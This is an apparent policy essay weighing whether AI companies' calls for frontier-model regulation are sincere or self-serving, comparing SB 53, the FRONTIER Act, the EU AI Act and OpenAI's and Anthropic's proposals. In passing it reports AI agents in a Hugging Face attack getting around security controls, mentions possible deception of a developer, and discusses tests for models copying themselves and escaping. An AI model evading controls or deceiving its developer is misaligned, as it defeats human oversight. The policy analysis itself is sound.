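Without the exemption, the smallest company would go from earning $15 million a year to losing $5 million, assuming it normally keeps 15% of its revenue as profit. The largest company can recover its $20 million by raising prices 0.2%, provided that it keeps its customers, and any further increase adds to its profit.

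Hviid and Olczak note in *Raising rivals' fixed costs* that the traditional theory of raising rivals' costs concerns variable costs, which grow with each unit sold. A fixed cost does not make it more expensive to serve one more customer, so a small firm that survives has no direct reason to charge more. The large company gains only if rivals close or never start, and only if those rivals would have kept its prices down.

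The exemption removes this motive with respect to small companies. The largest company still pays $20 million, but the smallest pays nothing, and no rival has to leave the market. Such exemptions exist in actual legislation. According to Frazier (2026), in *How to Handle "The Adolescence of Technology" Like Adults*, Amodei cites the $500 million revenue line in SB 53 and the RAISE Act as a way to spare smaller developers.

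A company just above the line gets no help. At $501 million in revenue, it pays 4% of its revenue, twenty times the share that the largest company pays. With a profit margin of 10% before the cost of the rule, a company earns $49.9 million at $499 million in revenue but only $30.1 million at $501 million. It then has to grow to about $699 million to earn as much as before. Some companies would stay small on purpose or sell themselves to a larger one. Legislators could avoid most of this by phasing the duties in as revenue grows.

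Frazier adds that startups dispute whether revenue exemptions spare them at all. Their objection is plausible, since a large customer could demand the same paperwork from an exempt supplier, though figures would help to test it.

### One national rule, known in advance

A company can also want regulation to lower its own costs, without wanting to hurt anyone. Suppose ten states each require a separate $3 million audit. A $20 million national audit that replaced all ten would save the company $10 million, even if it were stricter than any of them. The saving would be a larger share of revenue for a small company than for a large one.

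The company saves this money only if the federal law prevents states from setting stricter rules. OpenAI's 2025 request for preemption therefore fits the commercial explanation well. Amodei's December promise to treat federal law mainly as a minimum that states can exceed gives up much of the saving.

A company may also benefit if the national standard matches its own practices. Yandle recounts that in the thirteenth century the weavers of London obtained a clause in Magna Carta requiring all cloth in the kingdom to have London's dimensions. In 2026 OpenAI favored what it called "reverse federalism", in which states build a baseline that Congress can later turn into federal law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (2026). A company that helps to shape the first state laws has a good chance of getting a national standard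 that suits it.

Legal certainty is valuable in itself. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million to build into a model before training and $50 million to add afterwards, and there is a 50% chance that a law will require it. A company that doesn't know whether the law will pass will build the safeguard in advance, and half the time it will have wasted $10 million. Knowing the law beforehand saves it $5 million on average. A firm decision not to legislate would provide the same certainty, so the wish for certainty explains why a company asks Congress to decide, but not why it asks for strict rules.

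### Acting early to forestall a stricter law

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) argue in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* that, because political campaigns take time and money, companies can discourage the public from campaigning by restraining themselves just enough to make it not worth the trouble.

Suppose a strict law would be worth 10 to the public, but the effort of getting it passed would offset 4 of that, leaving a net gain of 6. If companies voluntarily offer restraint worth slightly more than 6, the public has no reason to campaign, because it already gets a little more than it would by campaigning. The companies avoid the strict law and give up slightly more than 6 instead of 10.

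Maxwell and colleagues found support for the theory in data on toxic chemicals. They used membership of conservation groups as a measure of the threat of regulation, and companies released less of the chemicals when membership grew. Later experiments tested the other half of the theory, the effect on people who want regulation. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, voters, activists and government officials became less inclined to seek strict environmental rules after companies adopted fairly modest voluntary programmes. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part, which is a reason for some caution about the accord that six AI companies signed at the White House in September.

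The same reasoning applies when a company supports a weak law to head off a stronger one. But this explanation requires a credible threat of a stronger law. In June 2026, when Amodei asked for binding rules, the Trump administration and a Republican Congress were unlikely to impose strict ones. The explanation has become more plausible since the midterms.

### Research on influence over AI policy

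People who study AI regulation mostly worry that AI companies want weak rules, while the usual suspicion is that they want strict ones to keep out competitors.

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on 17 interviews, conducted in January and February 2024, with experts from government, universities and civil society, none of whom worked for a company that developed general-purpose AI. The paper defines a policy as captured only if industry influence produced it and it goes against the public interest, so successful lobbying for a law that serves the public interest does not count as capture.

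Most of the experts feared that capture would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy against competitors, and two of the three were doubtful. One said AI developers were not looking for protection because they had not yet commercialised their products successfully. That argument was reasonable in early 2024 but is much less so now that Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public. The other said regulatory barriers hardly matter when a training run costs a billion dollars, which still seems right for frontier models. A former congressional staffer described something closer to Salop and Scheffman's theory, in which a large company wants the law to codify what it already does so that its competitors have to match it.

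The experts named agenda-setting, or shaping which problems and solutions policymakers discuss, as a channel of influence in 15 of the 17 interviews. Advocacy came up in 13, influence over academic research in 10, and the selective release or withholding of information in nine. Even so, most did not think that American AI policy had been captured. These are informed opinions from a small group, given before any of the 2026 proposals existed.

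AI has features that make regulatory capture likely. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists rapid innovation, a regulator that knows less than the industry, and resources concentrated in a few companies.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tested whether companies bury regulators in technical material, by comparing the sources that different types of commenter cited in 2,664 public comments on 40 federal requests for comment and proposed rules about AI. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than others, while universities, government bodies and civil society groups supplied significantly more research and legal sources. Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that public comments alone let industry capture regulators through information.

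The study measures the evidence people submitted to the public file. It doesn't capture private meetings, which leave no citations there, or show whether the evidence changed a rule. It also leaves out PDF comments shorter than two pages, most of which came from individuals.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, are far more alarmed and want the public to treat capture as an emergency. They listed 27 mechanisms of capture, from lobbying to "ethics washing", and found 249 instances in 100 news articles. Companies and officials most often justified these practices by arguing against rules, saying that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles) or that it is red tape (15).

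The numbers depend heavily on which articles the researchers chose and who labelled them. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the 25 articles from the researchers' own collection, but in only 3% of the 75 from Reuters. Two people labelled each article. At first they picked exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles and had no mechanisms in common for 35, and they settled their differences by discussion. The study is a useful catalogue of methods, but it does not measure how much capture there is, and Birhane and colleagues do not claim that it does.

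*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence (2025)*, which comes from a very different political direction, also doubts that technology companies want barriers. It argues that in recent decades these companies have rarely lobbied for barriers and have more often turned existing rules to their advantage. It expects an AI regulator to face pressure from other groups as well, such as lawyers, media companies and the healthcare industry, whose business AI threatens. Their position would resemble that of the butter producers threatened by margarine in Stigler's account.

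If the research is right, executives who resist rules deserve at least as much suspicion as those who ask for them. Nvidia, for example, sells more chips when developers hurry. Accusations of regulatory capture can also be self-serving, and Wei and colleagues cite statements by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz among the apparent examples.

### The accusation against Amodei

In June 2026, Amodei proposed that the government should be able to block dangerous models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted renewed accusations that he wanted strict rules to lock in Anthropic's dominance and that his frightening scenarios were marketing.

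The accusation about dominance has some merit. Anthropic already tests its models for dangerous abilities, so mandatory testing would cost it less than it would cost a company starting from nothing. The Next Web made the same point about the rules OpenAI requested in September, arguing that a well-resourced frontier lab already does everything on the list, while a smaller company would have to build a department to comply.

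Amodei's general answer, from January, is that the law should exempt smaller companies that are unlikely to build frontier models. This is a good answer in the case of startups, for the reasons in the table. His critics then have to name a rival above the threshold that the rule would hurt more than it hurts Anthropic. Google and Meta are poor candidates because they can easily afford auditors.

The rules are more likely to disadvantage newer developers just above the revenue threshold, and companies above it that publish their models' weights, since these companies could not comply with a duty to withdraw a model after release. Frazier also warns that high compliance costs and vague safety standards could favour incumbents and so worsen the concentration of power that Amodei says he fears.

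But I would not expect a company that cared only about profit to choose this regulator. A power to block models would first affect whichever company is about to release the most capable one, which is often Anthropic. The administration that would have held the power had already acted against Anthropic. A cynic could reply that Anthropic expected a friendlier government later, or expected Congress to refuse.

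When a company warns that its model is dangerous, it also tells customers that the model is powerful. Marketing could therefore explain the frightening scenarios, but it explains less well why companies ask the government to take power over releases, since the warnings would have worked as advertising without that request.

### Telling sincere requests from self-serving ones

Most requests for regulation are poor evidence of motive, because a sincere company and a self-serving one would both make them. If a sincere company would support a certain bill 90% of the time and a self-serving one 80% of the time, a company's support multiplies the odds that it is sincere by only 9/8. Support is stronger evidence when the bill would lose the company business. If a sincere company would support such a bill 60% of the time and a self-serving one only 5% of the time, support multiplies the odds by 12.

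The most useful cases are therefore those in which the public interest and the company's profits diverge. They can show whether the company supports duties that go beyond what it already does, and whether it still supports them when a rival could comply more cheaply. The Next Web notes that OpenAI asked for a legal duty to report incidents in which a model gets around security controls, shortly after it had such an incident itself. This counts in OpenAI's favour, but only moderately, because Anthropic and Meta had had similar incidents and would also have to report them.

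A company's private conduct is better evidence of its views on regulation than its speeches. Wei and colleagues write that many companies that support AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private. The draft amendments a company sends to legislators, and the positions of the trade associations it funds, can show whether its public support is sincere.

Timing is harder to interpret. OpenAI has changed its position since 2023, perhaps because it learned from events, or perhaps because it was following the politics. Amodei asked for binding rules in a hostile climate, which looks more like conviction, but asking for a law that has no chance of passing also carries little risk. His support will be stronger evidence of conviction in 2027 if a serious bill comes to a vote.

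Voluntary restraint is also ambiguous evidence of sincerity, since Maxwell and colleagues would expect it from a company trying to avoid a law. It is better evidence if the company still supports the law afterwards. The same tests apply to opponents of regulation. Huang may well believe that new rules are unnecessary, but his opposition would be more informative if slower AI development did not also threaten his sales.

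### Why a mixed motive does not settle the question

Salop and Scheffman distinguish the dominant firm's profit, the injury to its competitors and the loss to consumers, because a practice can have one of these effects without the others. An assessment of a safety rule also has to include the harm the rule prevents to people outside the market.

Suppose a rule costs the leading companies $100 million a year and lets them collect $150 million more from their customers. They gain $50 million, which gives them a commercial reason to ask for the rule. After paying the higher prices, the public is $350 million better off if the rule prevents $500 million of expected harm to them, but $50 million worse off if it prevents only $100 million. The companies' motive is the same in both cases, so nobody can tell from it whether the rule benefits the public.

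Real rules are often mixed in this way. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes how the economist Sam Peltzman softened Stigler's thesis by arguing that a rule can be good for health or safety on balance and still reduce competition. In his first example, drug companies must prove that new medicines are safe and effective, which large firms can afford far more easily than small innovators. In his second, the Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010 aimed to make American banks safer, but their costs led many smaller banks to leave the business.

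If a company stands to gain from a low revenue threshold, a definition of safety that matches its own procedures, or preemption, legislators should have someone outside the company check those clauses.

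## What executives propose for the most powerful models

OpenAI and Anthropic each published a plan for a federal law on frontier models in June 2026, and Amodei added five principles for legislation in November. Both plans would require developers to test their models and report serious incidents. The companies disagree about whether the government should be able to stop a model that fails testing, and OpenAI now proposes less government power over such models than Altman did in 2023.

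### Altman's licensing agency

Answering senators at a hearing in 2023, Altman proposed three measures. A new agency would license any AI project above a certain scale of capability, and could take the licence away. The agency would also set safety standards, including tests of whether a model can copy itself and escape from its developer's computers. Outside experts would audit models against those standards.

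Under a licence, the developer has to satisfy the agency before it can sell the model, so a slow or underfunded agency delays companies. This delay is a real drawback and one way a licence can become the barrier to entry that Stigler described. But the public is not exposed to a dangerous model just because officials ran out of time. OpenAI's 2026 plan reverses the default of keeping a model off the market until the agency is satisfied.

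### The main bill and the White House accord

The main bill before Congress is the FRONTIER Act. Obernolte, a California Republican, and Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in the House on 23 July 2026, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The bill grew out of a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages called the Great American AI Act. BillTrack50, a legislative database, lists three sponsors from each party.

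After the Hugging Face attack, Suhas Subramanyam, one of the FRONTIER Act's Democratic sponsors, wanted to add rules on containing models and pushed for a committee vote in September (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). The bill was still pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee early that month, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. If Congress does not pass it before the new members take their seats in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

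In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six AI firms signed on 29 September 2026, the companies promised four layers of controls and audits. Open Magazine names Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI as signatories and places Anthropic and Nvidia at the meeting, which would make six if both signed. A Webindia123 headline calls the accord "morally binding" (*Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence*, 2026), and Kanchwala reports in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* that it creates no legally binding rules.

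### Who is covered

Amodei's June plan would apply to models above a compute threshold, an amount of computation used in training. California's SB 53 draws the line at 10²⁶ operations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" from 10²⁵. A common estimate multiplies the number of parameters in a model by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in its training data, and then by six. For a model with 500 billion parameters and 30 trillion tokens, that gives

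6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁵ operations,

which is well above the European line and just below the Californian one.

A developer can estimate the amount of computation used to train a model before training starts, and an inspector can check it against records of chip use. But computation is only a rough guide to danger, because as training methods improve, a model below the threshold can do what only models above it could do a year earlier. Lehane asks for "capability-based" regulation instead, which would track the danger more closely. However, somebody would have to test a model's capabilities before knowing whether the law's testing requirement applies to it.

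The FRONTIER Act would cover developers that spend substantial amounts on AI research and development, a threshold the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte defends as a way to leave smaller innovators alone. According to the newsletter Policy Gradients, every frontier developer would have to publish a report on each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents. A large developer would also need an outside party to certify that it complies with its chosen safety framework. Only a very large one would need a licensed verifier to judge whether its safety practices are adequate. The adequacy review matters because a company with a lax framework can pass the compliance check by following it.

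OpenAI promises that its plan would spare startups. Khan (2026) doubts this in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology as a provision-by-provision markup of OpenAI's blueprint. The audits and evaluations would still impose a cost when a startup enters the frontier tier, and OpenAI doesn't specify where that tier begins or who would pay. A company just above a revenue threshold faces the same problem, but under OpenAI's plan nobody can yet say which companies would be affected.

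### What is tested, and when

Amodei's June plan limits mandatory testing to four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. In November he kept the first three, added other national security risks, and dealt with automated research separately. OpenAI's similar list covers cyberattacks, the main weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, misalignment (a model pursuing a goal in ways people did not intend), and progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with little or no human work.

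Neither list includes privacy, discrimination, fraud or lost jobs. Khan considers this narrow definition of safety the most consequential framing choice in OpenAI's document. The definition is defensible because catastrophes are the worst outcomes and a short list is easier to administer. It is also convenient for OpenAI because it omits the harms that prompt most AI regulation, and covering them would mean continuing costs for a company that sells products.

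The two companies also propose testing at different times. OpenAI proposes a mandatory government evaluation before public release. Amodei's November principles call for a risk assessment each time a company begins training a new frontier model or deploys one internally. The July attack is a reason to test earlier. OpenAI's plan partly covers internal use through periodic outside assessments, but these would not necessarily happen before a particular model is used internally.

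OpenAI wants evaluators to test a system as deployed, with its classifiers and other safeguards. This is fair to the developer because customers get the whole system. But someone who steals the weights gets only the model, so a good result for the whole system is less reassuring if the developer's security is poor. Both companies would therefore require protection for model weights.

### Who does the testing

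OpenAI's blueprint makes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small body in the US Department of Commerce, the main evaluator. OpenAI would give CAISI permanent legal status, more money and freedom to hire quickly, and then require the most capable models to undergo its evaluation. Separately, each large developer would hire an independent auditor every year, and organisations certified by CAISI would carry out periodic technical assessments.

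Khan objects that the company being audited chooses and pays the auditor, and that hardly any qualified auditors exist. Private assessors are useful when there is too much work for the government, as with the American scheme for approving cloud services, but there are only about five frontier laboratories. The government could test their models itself, which might be quicker to set up and would keep the work close to the classified information that some of the tests require.

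A government evaluator would need to hire people who have worked at frontier laboratories, because few others have the expertise, but those laboratories pay far better. Khan reports that the draft House bill implied funding of about $100 million a year, and expects scarce experts and classified computer systems to strain that budget more than running the tests would. Staff who come from the laboratories and expect to return to them would also have divided loyalties, so the agency would need rules on conflicts of interest and waiting periods between jobs. OpenAI proposes temporary postings in government but does not mention such rules.

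Under Anthropic's June framework, the evaluator could be either an agency or a group of private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. Developers would have to hire at least one independent evaluator with no financial ties to them. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Anthropic also proposes a system for rating and assigning evaluators, so that companies can't choose the most lenient one. That system answers Khan's first objection better than anything in OpenAI's plan.

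### Embedded evaluators

Amodei wants a law that gives embedded evaluators "roughly employee-like access" to a company's safety practices and risk controls. An embedded evaluator works inside the company over a long period, whereas an ordinary evaluator receives a model, tests it for a few days or weeks and writes a report. Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, compares embedded evaluators to bank supervisors. Large American banks have long had government examiners who spend much of their time on site, reading internal reports and talking to staff.

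The advantage is that the evaluator can see things that never show up in a finished model, such as a warning that managers ignored, a test that staff ran five times until the model passed, or a model already working on its successor. Anthropic agreed in October to an outside assessment by METR. In November METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026). That would be very hard to learn by testing a released model.

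Bank examiners work for the state and can order changes, whereas METR is a nonprofit that Anthropic let in voluntarily and can ask to leave unless a law prevents it. Reviewers who share an office with a company's staff for months can also come to see things the company's way, which is one reason to rotate them.

### Who can stop a model

Under OpenAI's proposal, CAISI would recommend changes but could not approve or block anything. The developer would decide what to do, publish the findings and explain its response. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, even for lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. For example, if five laboratories each submitted two models in a quarter and CAISI could finish only four evaluations, six of the ten models could be released without a completed evaluation.

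Khan concludes that "mandatory" comes close to meaning "advisory". An evaluator that cannot withhold permission works like a government team that attacks a model to find its weaknesses and must publish what it finds. One advantage of this design is that no single official can stop a company from releasing a model to the public. Khan thinks it is workable for most risks because publicity and the fear of lawsuits influence companies. They are of little use against a catastrophe, because neither can undo it. Khan suggests giving an overloaded evaluator a limited extension of the deadline.

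Amodei's June plan would let the government block or deter a model's deployment if an outside assessment finds unacceptable risk in one of the four areas. In November he extended the proposal to cover training and internal use. He also wants a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions, which is a reasonable concern after the Pentagon's attempt to label Anthropic a security risk.

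The FRONTIER Act falls between the two. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model, even one used only internally, but only if it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. According to PolicyRisk's *FRONTIER Act*, the bill defines catastrophic risk as harm that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage, the same figures CNA reported from Anthropic's leaked draft. The requirement that the risk be imminent may be harder to meet. A model that helps someone build a biological weapon over six months is very dangerous on the day of its release, but a court might not call the danger imminent. The power is therefore better suited to responding to an accident that is already happening than to acting on a bad test result.

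### Incident reports

California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours. Anthropic's June framework sets a 15-day limit for reporting serious security incidents.

The definition of an incident matters more than the deadline. SB 53 counts a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, so the attack would not qualify on that ground. It might qualify if the agents had also deceived OpenAI to get around its controls. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026) lists loss of control as an incident without mentioning injury, and also lists theft of model weights and deception of the developer.

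OpenAI's June blueprint covered only incidents involving deployed models. In September Lehane asked for a duty that also applies during development and evaluation. Developers would have to notify another organisation promptly in writing if a model got around that organisation's security without authorisation and materially accessed, altered or destroyed protected systems or confidential information. Lehane also wants to require developers to monitor their models for misaligned behaviour and demonstrate that their safeguards work.

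No reporting duty works well for open models, because, as Khan points out, a developer that has published a model's weights cannot see what other people do with them.

### Penalties

California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53. The RAISE Act caps fines at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The EU can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, California's maximum is 0.01% of revenue per violation, and the EU's is $300 million. A $1 million fine would do little to deter a company that expects to earn an extra $50 million by releasing a model a month early.

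The executives have been vague about how much companies should pay. Anthropic's June framework includes civil penalties for false statements. OpenAI asks for "enforceable consequences" without naming an amount, and for liability for severe harms with no blanket safe harbour (a general legal shield for companies). Khan calls this a stance rather than a standard. Liability usually depends on how a company behaved, for example whether it was negligent, while OpenAI's wording refers to the size of the harm. It also doesn't specify whether following all the rules would make a company immune or only be evidence that it took care.

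### Speed limits on recursive self-improvement

Amodei's fourth principle is a "speed limit". One way to impose it is a waiting period during which a developer may not use a significantly more capable new model to improve future models. He recommends 60 to 90 days, but The Straits Times notes that Anthropic has imposed only 14 days on itself. Parekh writes that Anthropic's staff can still use the new model for safety and security work during that time, and that Amodei calls the company's voluntary steps experiments.

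A simple calculation shows what the waiting period would do. Suppose the next model takes 180 days of research with the existing tools, and the new model makes research *s* times faster. After a wait of *w* days at the old speed, 180 − *w* days' worth of work remains, so the next model takes

*w* + (180 − *w*) / *s* days.

| Waiting period | Next model if research is 2 times faster | Next model if research is 10 times faster |
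|---|---|---|
| None | 90 days | 18 days |
| 14 days | 97 days | 31 days |
| 60 days | 120 days | 72 days |
| 90 days | 135 days | 99 days |

When AI makes research twice as fast, a 14-day wait delays the company by only a week. When AI makes it ten times as fast, the same rule adds 13 days to an 18-day cycle. The rule becomes more restrictive as the danger grows, without anyone having to amend it. Even if research became almost instantaneous, each model would still take at least as long as the wait, so a company could build about 26 generations a year with a 14-day wait and about four with a 90-day wait. This supports the longer wait, because 26 generations a year would leave people very little time to understand any of them.

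The rule would be difficult to enforce. Someone would have to decide when a model is "significantly" more capable, and a tool that finds errors in training code helps both safety and capability research. A company could also train a series of slightly better models, each too similar to the last to trigger the wait. Only people inside the company would be likely to notice, so enforcement depends on embedded evaluators.

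Amodei's fifth principle is broader and would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when AI systems above a specified capability level get built in a given jurisdiction. In Parekh's account of Amodei's version, a model that crossed a capability threshold without matching gains in safety and security could not go ahead. A waiting period restricts only one way of going faster, so a company could compensate by buying more chips. A pacing rule would prevent that, but it needs reliable measures of both capability and safety.

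### The proposals beside the law in force

Besides safety plans and incident reports, the three state laws all include public reporting on evaluations of catastrophic risk, whistleblower protection and enforceable accountability, according to OpenAI (2026). California also requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, but lets them decide most of what the frameworks contain.

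The EU goes further and requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties, evaluate a model itself, and require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Many American companies have accepted at least part of this system, and OpenAI says it was the first US company to sign the code of practice that accompanies the law.

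| Scheme and status | Who is covered | Who tests | Who can stop a model | Reports and penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | The developer | Nobody | Critical incidents within 15 days; up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Much as in California | The developer | Nobody | Incidents within 72 hours; up to $1 million, then $3 million |
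| Illinois SB 315, passed in 2026 | Frontier developers | Developers report on their risk evaluations | Nobody | Safety incidents; sanctions for breaches |
| EU AI Act, enforceable since August 2026 | Models with systemic risk, presumed from 10²⁵ operations | The developer; the Commission can also test | European Commission | Serious incidents; up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| FRONTIER Act, pending bill | Frontier developers, in tiers by spending and revenue | The developer, with outside checks in the upper tiers | Commerce Secretary, if catastrophic risk is imminent | Critical incidents, to the Commerce Department |
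| White House accord, voluntary, September 2026 | Six AI firms | The firms and outside auditors | Nobody | No legal penalty |
| Altman's proposal, 2023 | Projects above a capability threshold | Outside experts, against an agency's standards | The licensing agency | Loss of the licence |
| OpenAI's proposals, June and September 2026 | The few most capable developers | CAISI and outside auditors | Nobody outside the company | Critical incidents and notice to victims; amounts unspecified |
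| Anthropic's plan, June 2026 | Models above a compute threshold | An agency or authorised private evaluators | The government, for four risks | Incidents within 15 days; penalties for false statements |
| Amodei's principles, November 2026 | Companies at or near the frontier | Agencies or licensed third parties, plus embedded evaluators | The government, including for internal use | Serious incidents; amounts unspecified |

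### A model that fails a cyber test

Suppose an American company with $10 billion in revenue finishes training a model and finds that it can break into a well-defended corporate network without human help in 60% of attempts. With the company's classifier switched on, the success rate falls to 10%. The company's published framework prohibits release if the rate is above 5%. The company wants to start selling the model in 60 days and to use it immediately to help develop the next model.

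Under California's SB 53, the company would violate the law by ignoring its own framework. It can improve the classifier until the success rate falls below one in twenty, or change the framework to permit one in ten, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. After either change, it publishes a report on the model and releases the model. California can fine the company for making false statements or breaking its current framework, but cannot stop the release. The law also does not prevent the company from using the model to start work on its successor.

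Under OpenAI's blueprint, the company sends the model to CAISI, which tests the version with the classifier. CAISI recommends restricting the most dangerous functions to verified security professionals. The company may refuse, publish the finding with its explanation, and release the model on day 60. If CAISI has not finished testing by its deadline, the company can release the model without a finding. OpenAI would also bar federal agencies from using frontier systems that have not had a recognised safety evaluation, though a model that did badly in its evaluation would apparently still qualify.

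Under Amodei's November principles, a company has to assess a model's risks before using it internally, and the embedded evaluators can see the result without waiting for a report. The government may block the model's release and internal use if it finds the risk unacceptable, after a process in which the company can presumably respond. If blocked, the company would probably strengthen the classifier, limit access and try again. Even if the government allows the model, the company has to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next one.

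The third scheme gives the most protection but also has the biggest drawback. A model that can break into networks can also help their owners find the weak points first. Lehane describes a "defenders window", a limited time when defenders can use frontier AI before attackers have anything comparable. If the government held back such a model for three months, hospitals and banks would lose some of that time. Releasing it to security teams first would be a sensible compromise, and a law could explicitly allow this.

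### Undefined terms and missing tests

The invented company had an exact limit of one success in twenty attempts, but it set that limit itself. OpenAI's blueprint bases its evaluations, whistleblower protections and liability rule on "severe risk" but never defines the phrase. An engineer who reported that the model succeeds in one attempt out of ten could not know in advance whether the law would protect the report. Amodei's "unacceptable risk" has the same weakness, at least in outline form.

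Khan cites the discouraging precedent of a 2022 law in which Congress required operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents. Four years later, there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident. The FRONTIER Act improves on this by putting numbers on the harm, but a figure of 50 victims doesn't specify how likely the harm has to be. The Act would give a new Under Secretary of Commerce 180 days for each of three sets of rules, including one on minimum requirements for safety frameworks.

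The cyber test in the example is one of the easier ones to design, because a model either gets into the network or does not. Khan writes that there are no agreed evaluation methods even for cyberattacks and weapons, and no accepted measurement at all for loss of control and recursive self-improvement. OpenAI proposes that CAISI develop the methods with the developers, using measurements that the developers supply. Some cooperation is unavoidable because the experts work for the developers. But whoever designs the benchmark largely decides what counts as dangerous, and Khan considers this a more durable form of influence than the statute itself.

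Khan would let companies contribute, but the public body would keep final authorship, publish its methods and have outsiders validate them. A similar fix would work for transparency reports. Under OpenAI's plan, the developer writes the framework and the report and decides what to redact, and the auditor checks only whether the developer followed that framework. If the developer also had to file an unredacted version with a regulator in confidence, the regulator could see whether the redactions hid a trade secret or a bad result.

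These tests and institutions will take years to build, but Congress could override state laws in a day. If it did so first, as Khan warns, SB 53 would stop applying before a replacement was working. Legislators can avoid this by keeping each state duty in force until its federal counterpart is operating.

### Models built abroad

None of the American proposals could stop a Chinese company from training a model in China. The EU's law applies to any company that offers a model on the European market, regardless of where the company trained it, and an American law could do the same. Such a law gives foreign developers a reason to comply if they want customers in that market. It has no effect on developers that stay out of that market, or on people who download published weights and use them for attacks.

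Amodei would try to limit what such a developer can build. According to Stanton, in addition to the controls on chip exports, he would block equipment for making chips, ban remote access from China to data centres, better protect weights and algorithmic secrets, and act against distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Parekh reports Amodei's estimate that American laboratories are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. In the table above, a 90-day wait adds 45 days to a cycle when AI doubles the speed of research. A quarter of a six-month lead would therefore be lost in a single generation, so the longer speed limit makes sense only if the controls on China work or China accepts a similar limit.

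In 2026 Altman called for a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and for an international forum led by the United States. The IAEA, a United Nations organisation founded in 1957, sends inspectors to check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. It cannot punish a country itself, but it can report one to the Security Council. The system works as well as it does partly because uranium and plutonium are hard to produce and can be counted. The nearest equivalents in AI are advanced chips and large data centres, which inspectors could also count. Model weights are much harder to track, since anyone who has a copy can make another in minutes.

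A forum led by the United States would be quicker to set up and could start with countries that already have institutes for testing AI. OpenAI's blueprint suggests using the network of those institutes to develop shared measurements, and in September Lehane also proposed common standards for deciding when development should slow or stop. But China has less reason to join a body led by its main rival. The best argument for trying the more ambitious option, a body that includes China, is that the IAEA had both the United States and the Soviet Union as members from the beginning, during the Cold War.

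## What the companies do when a bill is on the table

An executive can ask for regulation for years without saying which clauses the company would accept. Once there is a bill, the company has to choose, and then write to a committee, talk to a governor's staff or give money to one side. Many accounts of what companies did at this stage come from people who took part in the dispute.

### OpenAI and the EU AI Act

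In September 2022, while the European Union was drafting its AI Act, OpenAI sent officials a white paper about the bill. One proposal could have put general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 in the "high-risk" category, which carries strict obligations. OpenAI argued that only some uses of GPT-3 were high-risk, not the system itself. Microsoft and Google had lobbied for a similar outcome. *Time* magazine revealed the paper in June 2023, a month after Altman asked the Senate for a licensing system. The text that the European Parliament approved that month did not treat general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk, although it added separate obligations for their developers. OpenAI said EU policymakers had asked for its comments.

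The paper is weaker evidence of hypocrisy than it looks, because OpenAI wrote it eight months before the testimony and before it released ChatGPT, and a company can want licences for much stronger models without wanting heavy duties on GPT-3. Altman's remark in London about a week after the Senate hearing is harder to explain. He said OpenAI would try to comply with the Act but might leave Europe if it could not, though he took this back within days.

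### SB 1047

California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest AI models to write safety plans and keep the ability to shut a model down, and it would have let the state sue them over catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and OpenAI said such rules should be left to the federal government. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, partly at the urging of OpenAI's lobbyists, according to Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy*.

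OpenAI's reason would be more convincing if the company had then campaigned for a federal law of similar strength. Instead, less than six months after the veto, it asked the federal government to override state laws in exchange for voluntary testing.

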